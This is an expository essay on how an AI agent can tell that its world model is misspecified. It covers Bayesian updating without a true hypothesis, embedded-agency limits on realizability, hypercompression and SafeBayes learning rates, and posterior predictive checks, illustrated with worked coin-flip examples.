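# How an AI agent can detect that its own world model is wrong

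## Hypothesis spaces and the ways a world model can be wrong

A world model is whatever an agent uses to predict what it will observe, given its actions. A chess program's world model is the rules of the game. A warehouse robot might have a map and a learned simulator of how boxes slide and tip. An agent plans by using its model to predict the result of each course of action, then choosing the one with the best predicted result, so errors in the model can lead to bad plans. An agent can only compare the models available to it. If none of them is true, which statisticians call misspecification, it may keep choosing the least inaccurate one.

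Researchers have not agreed on a narrower meaning of "world model". In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds that they use the term for predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators and models that produce future observations and actions together. Large language models may also count as implicit world models, since the text they learn to predict describes many events, actions and consequences.

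An agent can also have a world model that nobody built into it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent reaches a wide enough range of multi-step goals with a bounded failure rate, its choices alone are enough to work out approximately how its environment responds to actions. The approximation improves as the agent becomes more competent or its goals get longer. The proof assumes a finite, fully observed environment whose rules never change, and it allows large relative errors about rare events. So a capable agent probably has a world model, but its competence is weak evidence that the parts it seldom uses are accurate.

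### Hypotheses, priors and log-loss

The standard way to handle uncertainty about which model is right is to give the agent many. Each candidate, or hypothesis, is a complete recipe that assigns a probability to anything the agent might observe. The hypothesis space is the set of possible worlds to which the agent gives any probability at all, and the prior is how it spreads its probability over them before seeing data. When evidence $e$ arrives, Bayes' rule turns the prior probability of each hypothesis $h$ into a posterior probability:

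$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

The denominator is the weighted average of the probabilities that the hypotheses assigned to $e$. A hypothesis gains weight if it assigned $e$ a higher probability than this average and loses weight if it assigned a lower one, while the total weight stays at one.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe an idealised agent that learns only in this way and is certain that some hypothesis in its space is the exact and complete truth. They call this agent a methodological fiction, and add that software now often approximates it.

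The log-loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. With base 2 logarithms, the loss is one bit for an outcome given probability 1/2, three bits for one given 1/8, and infinite for one the forecaster had ruled out. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, gives the usual reason for preferring this score, which is that no other score depends solely on the probability given to the observed outcome and still rewards a forecaster, on average, for stating the true probabilities.

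Even a perfect forecaster suffers some log-loss if the world is random. The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures the avoidable part, the average extra log-loss from predicting with distribution $Q$ when $P$ is true:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time and the forecaster thinks it is fair. The KL divergence of the true distribution from the forecaster's is $0.75 \log_2 1.5 + 0.25 \log_2 0.5$, or about 0.19 bits per flip. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

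The best-fitting hypothesis is the member of the hypothesis space with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent's world models as misspecified if, for some action the agent could take, even the best-fitting hypothesis has a KL divergence above zero. The opposite assumption, called realizability, is that the hypothesis space contains the true process and the prior gives it positive probability. Game theorists say that such a prior has a grain of truth.

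### Wrong weights, missing hypotheses and changed worlds

An agent can have the right hypothesis but give it too little weight. Suppose it considers a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, and starts out 99% sure the coin is fair, when the coin is actually biased. Each flip shifts the odds toward the biased coin by 0.19 bits on average, which is the KL divergence between the two hypotheses. Prior odds of 99 to 1 amount to 6.6 bits, so the agent needs about 35 flips to reach even odds and about 70 to become 99% sure of the truth. With a stronger prior it needs more flips, but Bayes' rule still corrects the weights.

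Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of a missing hypothesis, because it multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. The agent also cannot assign any probability to all its hypotheses being wrong, since their posterior probabilities must sum to one. If they all predict badly, the ones that predict least badly gain probability. Jewson notes that more data shrinks the influence of the prior but generally does not cure misspecification.

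*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) considers a robot that plans with a fixed vocabulary of properties and a table of how its actions change them. The environment may contain objects, properties or effects that the robot's model lacks. For example, if a drawer is locked and the robot has no concept of "locked", no number of failed pulls will make it more confident that the drawer is locked.

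A model that was once right can also become wrong. The language agent in *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) stores a list of beliefs about its surroundings. Some of these, such as where objects are or whether a door is open, can go out of date without the agent doing anything. The agent can look again, but this may use a step it could have used for the task.

Updating handles change well enough if the hypothesis space includes worlds that change in the relevant way, but many spaces don't. Suppose an agent assumes that a coin's bias is constant and has seen it land heads 500 times in 1,000 flips. If someone then swaps in a two-headed coin, after 100 straight heads the agent's estimate of the probability of heads will have risen only from 0.50 to about 0.55, because the old flips count as much as the new ones.

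This error could also count as a missing hypothesis, since the agent lacks "the coin changed at flip 1,000," but it is worth treating separately because the remedy is different. An agent in a changed world can recover by discarding old data or looking again, and neither would help the robot with the locked drawer. All of these errors are hard to tell apart at first because the agent initially sees only that its predictions do worse than expected.

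### The alternating coin

A small example of a missing hypothesis, easy to check by hand, is a coin whose flips strictly alternate. An agent watches the flips and makes two assumptions: the flips are independent, and the coin has some fixed probability $\theta$ of landing heads. The agent does not know $\theta$, so it uses a uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 alike. Its hypothesis space is a continuous line of coins, running from one that never lands heads to one that always does. The coin with bias $\theta$ gives any particular sequence of $h$ heads and $t$ tails the probability

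$$\theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{t}$$

The actual sequence alternates forever, HTHTHTHT..., so each flip determines the next. No value of $\theta$ describes this process, because under every value the flips are independent.

If the coin had been an ordinary one that lands heads 30% of the time, the hypothesis space would have contained the truth. (Strictly, a uniform prior gives any single value of $\theta$ probability zero. With a continuum of hypotheses, the usual requirement is that every neighbourhood of the truth has positive probability, which a uniform prior satisfies.) The prior is about as broad as a prior over biases can be, and the agent can watch as many flips as it likes, but it can't learn a pattern that its hypothesis space doesn't contain, even though a person would see that pattern within ten flips.

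### Why an agent inside its world cannot count on realizability

One response is to give the agent a bigger hypothesis space. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, gives some probability to every computable environment, with more weight on those that shorter programs can produce. If the world is computable, AIXI's prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true environment some probability.

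Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object in *Embedded Agency* that AIXI is itself uncomputable, so it has to be bigger and more powerful than any world it considers. They compare such an agent to someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game and can hold every possible game in mind. A real agent is embedded in the world it is trying to predict. Three obstacles to realizability follow.

An agent with limited memory can't store a detailed model of a world that contains it and much else, let alone a collection of such models. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for an agent that runs as a computation inside its environment. The agent's capacity is finite and smaller than the environment's, and there are patterns of behaviour it cannot realise however large it grows.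 The paper concludes that such an agent does best to keep adapting, given an objective that rewards continual learning.

The world also contains the agent. A fully detailed model would have to include the agent's own model, which would need to be as big as the whole agent. Even with unlimited room, the model could fail, because the agent's predictions are events in the world and can affect what they predict. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a road is still under construction, and the construction team will see the map and build so as to prove it wrong, so no map can be accurate. AIXI has a related problem when it tries to predict itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its hypothesis space, so a history that includes AIXI's own actions comes from a process outside that space.

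The world also contains others who model the agent. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who both want to win cannot both predict each other better than chance. If each simulates the other to work out the other's move, the simulations nest forever. For this reason, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) sets aside standard results about Bayesian agents in such settings. Those results assume that the true environment is in the agent's hypothesis space, but the environment may contain agents with policies much like the agent's own. Some mathematical constructions restore a grain of truth even here, though Demski and Garrabrant note that the ones they discuss need agents with unlimited processing power.

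A short program can generate an enormous world, so an agent's small size does not in principle prevent it from holding a correct description of a large one. Demski and Garrabrant grant this. But an agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions and still be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. Updating by Bayes' rule requires $P(e \mid h)$, the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence, and an agent that can't compute this number can't credit the hypothesis when it is right. For updating, a true hypothesis whose predictions the agent can't compute is not much better than a missing one.

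*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts two sides of an empirical dispute about where AI is heading. Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis" holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. The "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues holds that as larger models solve more tasks, fewer solutions remain open to them, and training may converge on whatever really generates the data. If that is right, an agent's small size may matter less than it seems, but it would still be hard for an agent to predict itself, or to predict others that are doing the same.

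### M-closed, M-complete and M-open

Statisticians have terms for how a list of candidate models, written M, can relate to the truth. The terms come from a 1994 book by José Bernardo and Adrian Smith, and *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) restates them.

A problem is *M-closed* if the true process is one of the models on the list, although nobody knows which. For example, someone may have loaded a die in one of six known ways. A problem is *M-complete* if a true model exists but is not on the list, and people use the listed models anyway because they are easier to compute with or explain. For example, a forecaster may trust a detailed simulation but have time to run only a few crude approximations to it. A problem is *M-open* if people know that the true process is not on the list but can't write it down because they lack the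 time, expertise or computing power.

In the M-complete case, one can detect errors by judging the listed models against a better model in the background, whereas in the M-open case one has only the data. In *Bayesian Aggregation*, Yao (2019) therefore recommends testing each model on observations that were not used to fit it, and calls the M-closed and M-complete views simplifications of reality that are rarely justified outside computer simulations.

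Usage of the term "M-open" varies. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) reserves it for problems where one does not assume that any true data-generating process exists. It gives online sales data as a possible example, because such data may contain nothing stable enough to learn from. In this sense of the term, "the best-fitting hypothesis" is meaningless, since there is no truth for a hypothesis to be close to. KL divergence from the truth fits the looser sense, in which a true process exists but nobody can specify it.

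An embedded agent is usually in the M-open situation. The Bayesian creature that Gelman and Shalizi describe reasons as if it were always in the M-closed one, since all its probability is on the list. (Some theorists replace the single prior with a credal set, a set of probability distributions held together as one belief with no weights among them, partly to avoid this.)

Gelman and Shalizi hold that the posterior probabilities of an agent's candidate models can't show that the truth is missing from among them, because they only rank the candidates against each other. The agent needs some other way of comparing its models with its data, and no such comparison can work in every case. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) proves this with a contrived example. The learner's only hypothesis is that the best prediction is 1/2 in every situation. In one world this is correct,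 because the outcomes are pure chance. In the others, a fixed rule, picked at random, determines the outcome in each situation, and the hypothesis is badly wrong. If there are so many situations that the learner hardly ever meets the same one twice, the data look the same in both kinds of world, and no algorithm can tell them apart much better than by guessing.

The alternating coin is a far easier case because there are only two situations to learn about, the flip after heads and the flip after tails, and both come up often. But the agent would have to think of looking at pairs of flips, and nothing in its hypothesis space gives it a reason to.

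## What Bayesian updating does when no hypothesis is true

After 100 flips of the alternating coin, the agent has seen 50 heads and 50 tails. Under its assumptions only these counts matter, so its posterior is the same as if a fair coin had landed heads 50 times in 100. The posterior centres on a bias of 1/2 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, which falls to 0.005 after 10,000 flips. The agent expects a log-loss of about one bit per flip, because that is the loss from forecasting a fair coin, and its actual loss matches. It becomes more certain of a false hypothesis, while its posterior and average loss are the same as they would be if the hypothesis were true.

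### With and without a grain of truth

When the prior does have a grain of truth, updating works very well. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved this in 1962, and QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an economics teaching project, goes through the proof. Let $Q$ be the true process and $P$ the agent's overall forecast, which is the average of its hypotheses weighted by the prior. Suppose that $P$ gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under $Q$. Then, with probability one under $Q$,

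$$\sup_A \left| P(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - Q(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \right| \to 0$$

The supremum runs over all events $A$, including events about the whole infinite future, so the agent eventually agrees with the truth about everything it will observe. The result doesn't guarantee agreement about what it would have observed had it acted differently. The condition holds if the agent's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true process a probability $w > 0$, because then $P(A)$ is at least $w\,Q(A)$ for every event.

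Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a particular set of hypotheses even if the model is incorrect. This set contains only the truth when the model is correct, but otherwise it may contain several hypotheses, and the posterior may never settle into a stable division of probability among them.

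For independent observations these are the best-fitting hypotheses. If $P^*$ is the true distribution of one observation, then by the law of large numbers $n$ observations shift the log-odds of $h_1$ against $h_2$ by roughly

$$n\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^* \,\|\, h_2) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^* \,\|\, h_1) \right]$$

How fast the odds shift depends only on the difference between the two divergences. If $h_1$ is closer to the truth by 0.01 bits per observation, it gains 10 bits on average every 1,000 observations, which multiplies the odds in its favor by about 1,000. This is true whether both hypotheses are nearly right or both are badly wrong.

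Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, worked out when and how fast the posterior gathers around the best-fitting hypothesis in very large hypothesis spaces. They assume independent draws from one fixed distribution and a best-fitting hypothesis at a finite KL divergence from it. Their two further conditions use a radius $\varepsilon_n$ that shrinks as the number of draws $n$ grows. First, the prior must put at least $e^{-Ln\varepsilon_n^2}$ of its probability near the best-fitting hypothesis, for some constant $L$. Second, the hypothesis space must be simple enough that the hypotheses further away can be sorted into at most $e^{n\varepsilon_n^2}$ groups, each of which the data can rule out as a whole. Each group must include all mixtures of its members, even mixtures outside the hypothesis space. If both conditions hold, nearly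 all the posterior ends up within a constant multiple of $\varepsilon_n$ of the best-fitting hypothesis.

An agent that wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still learn the right curve through its data, but its stated uncertainty may be wrong. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows this with an agent that estimates an average and assumes that its measurements have variance 1. The width of its 95% interval depends on this assumption and the number of measurements, not on how scattered they actually are. If the true standard deviation is 3, the interval contains the true average only about 49% of the time. More data doesn't help, because the interval narrows as fast as the error shrinks.

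### Two wrong coins

Suppose an agent considers just two hypotheses, a coin that lands heads 25% of the time and one that lands heads 75% of the time, and gives each a prior probability of 1/2. The coin is in fact fair. Each head is three times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first, and each tail three times as probable under the first, so after $H$ heads and $T$ tails the log-odds in favour of the 75% coin are

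$$(H - T)\,\ln 3$$

In 100 flips of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10. If the coin lands heads 55 times, the odds are $3^{10}$, or about 59,000 to 1, in favour of the 75% coin over the 25% coin. Yet that sequence is about 7,300 times as probable under a fair coin as under the 75% coin. The agent never makes this comparison, because the fair coin is not in its hypothesis space.

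The two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, about 0.21 bits per flip each, so on average the evidence favors neither and the log-odds wander at random. The typical difference between the numbers of heads and tails grows with the square root of the number of flips. After 10,000 flips it is around 100, which puts the odds at more than $10^{47}$ to 1 for one of the hypotheses. But the difference keeps returning to zero however long the flips continue, so the agent never settles, as Berk described. Each time the difference changes sign, the agent switches from near-certainty in one false hypothesis to near-certainty in the other.

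A similar problem occurs when biologists reconstruct evolutionary trees from genetic data. *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution* (*Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*) describes Bayesian analyses that become increasingly certain of an incorrect tree as data accumulate. This happens when the candidate trees are almost equally wrong and the data set is very large.

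Someone who watched only the agent's beliefs could easily miss the error too. If an agent's model is right, its posteriors must average to its prior over many repetitions. The agent with two coins passes this test because, by symmetry, it ends up nearly certain of each false coin about equally often. More generally, Molavi (2025) shows in *Misspecified Bayesianism* that if there are finitely many possible states and the prior rules none of them out, almost any posterior could have come from Bayesian updating on some wrong model.

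### Blocks that double in length

The agent from the alternating-coin example, with its uniform prior over biases, can do worse than miss a pattern. Its probability that the next flip lands heads follows Laplace's rule, $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ flips. Suppose the flips come in blocks that double in length, starting with one head, two tails, four heads and eight tails. After the block of 512 tails, the agent has seen 682 tails in 1,023 flips and gives tails a probability of about 2/3. The next 1,024 flips are all heads. The agent returns to even odds after 341 of them, and by the end of the block it gives heads a probability of about 2/3, but the next 2,048 flips are all tails.

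At the end of every block, the agent assigns a probability of about 2/3 to an outcome that will not occur at all in the next block, and it favours the wrong side for the first third of that block. Its estimate of the probability of heads swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. The frequency of heads never converges, so the posterior has no fixed best-fitting bias to converge to. A forecaster who expected each flip to repeat the last would be wrong only nine times in those 1,023 flips, not counting the first.

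A weaker guarantee does survive. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as part of Demski and Garrabrant's series on embedded agents, points out that a Bayesian agent's total log-loss never exceeds that of any hypothesis $h$ in its space by more than $-\log_2 P(h)$ bits. This is because its overall forecast gives the data at least $P(h)$ times the probability that $h$ gives them. The agent with two coins therefore never falls more than one bit behind the better of them, in total, however long it watches. (With a continuum of biases the bound grows, but only with the logarithm of the number of flips.)

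The guarantee is weak if every hypothesis predicts badly, and it covers only log-loss. According to MIRI, the posterior can still oscillate forever, probabilities can be uncalibrated, estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad, and the agent may misjudge hidden variables and causal structure. An agent that uses its model to choose actions usually needs to avoid some of these failures.

### When the posterior gathers on worse models

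The agent may also move away from its best-fitting hypothesis even when there is only one and it has plenty of prior weight. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found this in an ordinary regression problem, where the task is to predict a number $y$ from a number $x$. They generated each data point by tossing a fair coin. If it landed heads, $x$ was a random number between −1 and 1 and $y$ was normally distributed noise with mean zero; if it landed tails, $x$ and $y$ were both zero.

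In an experiment by Grünwald and van Ommen, the right curve was the flat line $y = 0$. The agent considered polynomials of degree 0 to 50, so the flat line was among its hypotheses. Its model was wrong only in assuming that the noise has the same variance everywhere. Yet with 100 data points, about half of them at (0, 0), the posterior favoured complicated polynomials that followed the noise. The points at (0, 0) caused this failure, even though they lie exactly on the right line. When the agent was trained only on the other points, it did very well.

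Their main experiment offered the agent up to 50 input variables, of which only four mattered. Again, half the points had no noise. The agent used too many variables, made large errors and underestimated how large they would be. It eventually recovered, but recovery took much longer with 100 variables. The extra variables did no harm when the noise really was the same at every point.

A Bayesian agent predicts with a weighted average of its hypotheses, and this average can behave in a way that none of them does. For example, many wiggly curves might all pass close to (0, 0) and disagree elsewhere. Their averaged prediction is then confident at $x = 0$ and vague everywhere else, which resembles the true pattern of noise. No single hypothesis can reproduce that pattern. The averaged prediction scores so well at the noiseless points that its total log-loss can be lower than that of the best-fitting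 hypothesis. Bayes' rule gives weight to a class of models, such as the polynomials of degree 20, according to the log-loss of the class's averaged prediction, so the complicated classes gain weight even though the individual curves in them are poor. But the average is good only by log-loss. Its central estimate of $y$ is wrong away from zero, and an agent that acted on that estimate would do badly.

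Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. It can happen only if some mixture of the hypotheses is closer to the truth than any single hypothesis is. The two wrong coins also meet this condition, since an equal mixture of them gives heads a probability of 1/2. If the model and prior were correct, the probability that the averaged prediction would beat a hypothesis drawn from the prior by $K$ or more units of log-loss (in natural logarithms) would be at most $e^{-K}$. In one run, the averaged prediction's lead over the best-fitting hypothesis passed 30 units after about 90 observations. But an agent can't measure that lead directly, because it doesn't know which hypothesis fits best.

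None of this contradicts the theorems about best-fitting hypotheses, which require much stricter conditions than those that suffice when the model is correct. Grünwald and van Ommen checked one of the weakest published sets of conditions and found that their problem violates it. They acknowledge that they chose the problem to cause trouble, and their experiments do not prove that the posterior would stay wrong forever with unlimited variables. But the effect is still present, though smaller, when the easy points have a little noise, and they cite similar overfitting on temperature records from Seattle's airport and air pollution data from London.

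### Lowering the learning rate

Their repair is to make the agent learn more slowly. Generalised Bayesian updating raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(h \mid e) \propto P(e \mid h)^{\eta}\,P(h)$$

With $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta = 0$ the agent never learns anything. With $\eta = 0.4$, roughly the value that worked in the polynomial example, ten observations count as four, so it takes more data to overcome the prior against complicated curves. If $\eta$ is small enough, no mixture can gain an advantage from the gap between the model and the truth, and under suitable conditions the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting hypothesis.

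The right value of $\eta$ depends on the unknown truth, so the agent has to estimate it. Treating $\eta$ as another unknown in the Bayesian model fails, because this again favors the averaged prediction and tends to give a value near 1. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm tries a grid of values, in these experiments from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it predicts each observation with a single hypothesis drawn from the posterior given the earlier observations, instead of averaging over the posterior. It then picks the $\eta$ with the lowest expected total log-loss for these draws. A single hypothesis can't benefit from hypercompression, so a value scores well only if the posterior is concentrated on hypotheses that each predict well. In the experiments, SafeBayes did far better than standard updating when the model was wrong, and about as well when it was right.

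Later work extended the repair and found limits to it. De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, proved that a suitable learning rate exists for a broad family of regression models with the wrong noise assumption, provided extreme outcomes are rare enough. They also found real data sets on which the slower updating clearly outperformed standard updating. But *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) includes a misspecified classification problem in which SafeBayes chose rates of about 0.95 to 0.99, which is almost standard updating. The share of its 95% intervals that contained the target fell from about 80% with 100 observations to about 60% with 400. A competing method, which tunes the rate to make intervals reliable, chose rates below 0.3 at 400 observations and kept the share at 95% or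 more. SafeBayes was designed to find good hypotheses, and the rate that does this doesn't necessarily produce reliable intervals.

There is still no agreed way to choose the rate. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) compared five methods on a regression with a missing variable. As the data grew, the rate chosen by SafeBayes settled near a constant, but the rate chosen by one common form of cross-validation fell roughly in proportion to $1/n$. At such a rate, the whole dataset never counts for more than a fixed number of observations, however large it gets.

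The choice of learning rate may soon stop mattering for prediction. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that once the posterior has gathered around one hypothesis, every fixed learning rate above zero gives nearly the same predictions. Those are the predictions of the best-fitting hypothesis, so if that hypothesis is miscalibrated, a lower rate won't fix it. Slower learning helps mainly before the posterior has gathered, when data are scarce or when, as in Grünwald and van Ommen's problem, it is gathering in the wrong place.

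A lower learning rate also adds nothing to the hypothesis space. With $\eta = 0.4$, the agent with two wrong coins has odds of 81 to 1 after its 55 heads in 100 flips, instead of 59,000 to 1. By 10,000 flips, though, the typical odds for a false hypothesis still reach about $10^{19}$ to 1. In the alternating-coin example, the same rate widens the posterior after 100 flips from a standard deviation of about 0.05 to about 0.08, but the agent still gives the next flip a 50% chance of heads.

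## Bayesian checks on the model as a whole

Bayes' rule only ranks hypotheses against one another, but the hypothesis space as a whole also implies what kind of data the agent should expect. The agent can compare this expectation with the data it got. Statisticians call this a predictive check. The check doesn't need a rival hypothesis, and it easily detects the alternating coin if the agent compares the right feature of the data.

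### Simulating data from the model

Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, describes scientific learning as an alternation between estimation and criticism. Estimation uses the posterior to find good values within a model. Criticism uses the model's overall forecast, made before seeing any data:

$$P(y) = \int P(y \mid h)\,P(h)\,dh$$

An agent can run this prior predictive check by simulation:

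1. Draw a hypothesis at random from the prior.
2. Use it to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one.
3. Compute a statistic, which is any number that summarises a data set, such as the number of heads.
4. Repeat many times, and see where the real value of the statistic falls among the simulated ones.

The share of simulated values at least as extreme as the real one is a p-value. If it is tiny, the model would hardly ever produce data like these, so the model or the prior is probably wrong.

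The posterior predictive check, which Donald Rubin developed in 1984, changes only the first step, in that the agent draws hypotheses from the posterior. It therefore tests whether the model, once fitted to the data, could have produced them. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996) extended the check to quantities that depend on the hypothesis as well as the data, such as the distance between the data points and the curve the hypothesis predicts.

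Here are both checks on 100 alternating flips, for the agent with a uniform prior over biases:

| Statistic | Real value | Simulated from the prior | Simulated from the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 50 | average 50, standard deviation 29 | average 50, standard deviation 7 |
| Switches between heads and tails | 99 | average 33, standard deviation 16 | average 49, standard deviation 5 |

The head count looks perfect in both checks. In the posterior check, the number of switches is ten standard deviations too high, and the probability of getting 99 switches is about 1 in $10^{30}$. In the prior check, it is only about four standard deviations too high, because the simulations include lopsided coins, which make the number of switches vary a lot. But no coin with independent flips is likely to switch every time, so the probability is still only about 2 in $10^{31}$.

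So the choice of statistic determines what the agent can detect. The posterior check could never find a problem with the head count, because the agent fitted its model to that number. If 90 of the 100 flips had been heads, the simulated counts would have centred on 89.

The default statistic for the prior check, $1/P(y)$, is large when the model gave the data a low probability. It doesn't help here because, with a uniform prior, every sequence with exactly 50 heads gets a p-value of about 0.01, whether it alternates or comes from an ordinary fair coin. The prior puts so much weight on lopsided coins that an evenly balanced sequence counts as a surprise. Bayarri and Berger (2000), in *P Values for Composite Null Models*, say the main weakness of prior predictive checks is that they test the model and the prior together, so a poor prior can make an excellent model look wrong.

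### Using the data twice

The posterior check is less sensitive to the prior, but it uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. Bayarri and Berger argue that this can make the check far too lenient. In one of their examples, the model assumes measurements are normally distributed around zero with an unknown variance, and the statistic is how far their average is from zero.

Suppose the agent's model assumes that measurements centre on zero, and four come out at 9.9, 10, 10 and 10.1. The assumption is obviously wrong, but the model can account for these measurements only with a huge variance, which makes an average of 10 not very surprising. The p-value is 0.12, and with four measurements it can't fall below that, however far from zero they are.

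Their remedy, the partial posterior predictive check, fits the model using only the information that the statistic leaves out. In this example, that is the scatter of the measurements around their own average. The scatter is tiny, so the fitted variance is small, and the p-value drops to about 1 in 7 million. (A better statistic would also have worked. If the agent divides the average by the scatter, the ordinary posterior check gives the same answer. But in complicated models such a statistic can be hard to find.)

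Leniency of this kind is common. Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000) show that if the typical value of the statistic depends on the unknown parameters, a true model's posterior p-values cluster around 1/2, even in large samples, instead of spreading evenly between 0 and 1. Partial posterior p-values do spread evenly in large samples. But according to *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (2014), the posterior check can also be too harsh, and can give a true model a p-value below 5% as much as 10% of the time.

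Another remedy is to hold out some of the data, and Moran, Blei and Ranganath proposed checks of this kind in 2024. The agent fits its model to one part of the data and compares simulations with the other part. If it fits the model to the first 50 alternating flips, the next 50 contain 49 switches, compared with about 24 in the simulations, which is still a difference of seven standard deviations. The head count in the second half is exactly 25, so holding out data doesn't help when the agent checks the wrong statistic. The partial check doesn't help either. The head count contains all the information about the coin's bias, so removing it leaves nothing to fit the model with. As *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) points out, the partial check then becomes the prior check.

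Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, correct the p-value from an ordinary posterior check. They simulate many data sets from the model, run the check on each one, and count how often the p-value is at least as low as the one from the real data. The corrected p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the model is right, but the agent has to refit its model to every simulated data set.

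Gelman (2013) disputes that there is anything to correct. The paper treats the p-value as a legitimate posterior probability that new data from the fitted model would be more extreme than the real data, and argues that it need not be spread evenly. Gelman gives one example where the check's low power is desirable, because the fitted model predicts well despite a vague prior, and another where the check seems inappropriate. This position is reasonable for a statistician who also plots the data. A lenient check is riskier for an agent that checks itself automatically, because the agent might take the 0.12 in the example above as reassurance.

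### Rejecting a model without an alternative

Statisticians also disagree about whether predictive checks are Bayesian. Box (1982) thought that Bayes' rule completely solves estimation and can help compare models. But its conclusions are always conditional on the models being considered, so Box held that the most essential part of model criticism needs a frequentist justification, based on how often a model would produce data like those observed.

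Gelman and Shalizi agree that the checks are non-Bayesian and think this is good. They are already sure that their models are false and expect almost any model to fail with enough data, so they want to learn how it fails. In a study of US elections, their first model let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income affected votes equally everywhere. Graphs of the data against the fitted model showed that this assumption was wrong. When they let the effect of income vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never computed the probability that any of the models was true.

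By around 1900, Mercury's orbit, the photoelectric effect and other anomalies had made it clear that Newtonian physics had serious problems, though no one yet had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

Mark Schervish takes the opposite view in his 1995 textbook, which Gelman and Shalizi quote. He argues that the hypothesis space should contain every distribution one is willing to entertain, so rejecting the whole space would mean giving up on probability models altogether. This is good advice for an agent that can list everything it might come to believe, which an embedded agent can't do.

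In *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, Kruschke (2013) accepts that checks are needed to escape the initial hypothesis space, but thinks each should end with an explicit, larger model. Kruschke generated 50 data points from a curve with some outliers and fitted a straight line to them. The curve was easy to see in a plot, but a statistic for curvature, which compared the two end points with two points in the middle, gave a p-value of 0.116, so the check would not have rejected the line. Kruschke then added a curvature term to the model, and its coefficient was 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26.

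The statistic used only four of the 50 points, so a better one would probably have found the curve. But Kruschke's complaint is partly that an analyst can keep trying statistics until one gives the desired answer. Bayarri and Berger, who defend checks without an alternative, see them as a tool for early exploration. If finding a suitable statistic takes hard work, they would rather spend the effort on formulating an alternative, and once there is one they recommend other methods, such as Bayes factors. (A Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two models gave to the data in advance.)

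The dispute matters less in practice than in philosophy, because both sides build a larger model after a failed check. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, share Gelman and Shalizi's criticism of the usual account of Bayesian inference but still defend Bayesian confirmation theory. Some AI agents now automate the whole sequence, such as the one in Murphy (2026), *Model Discovery Agent*, which uses a language model to propose new hypotheses when its predictions fail. When an agent can't yet think of an alternative model, I side with Gelman and Shalizi, because it is still useful to know that the current one is failing.

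### The hypothesis that something else is true

A Bayesian might try to do without such checks by adding one more hypothesis, "something else is true". Philosophers call this the catch-all. Abner Shimony discussed it in 1970, and John Earman returned to it in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). It lets the agent give some probability to all its other hypotheses being wrong. To update that probability, however, the agent needs to know how probable the data are if something else is true:

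$$P(e \mid \text{catch-all}) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \text{catch-all})\,P(e \mid h)$$

The sum runs over hypotheses that nobody has formulated, with weights that nobody has assigned, so it has no definite value.

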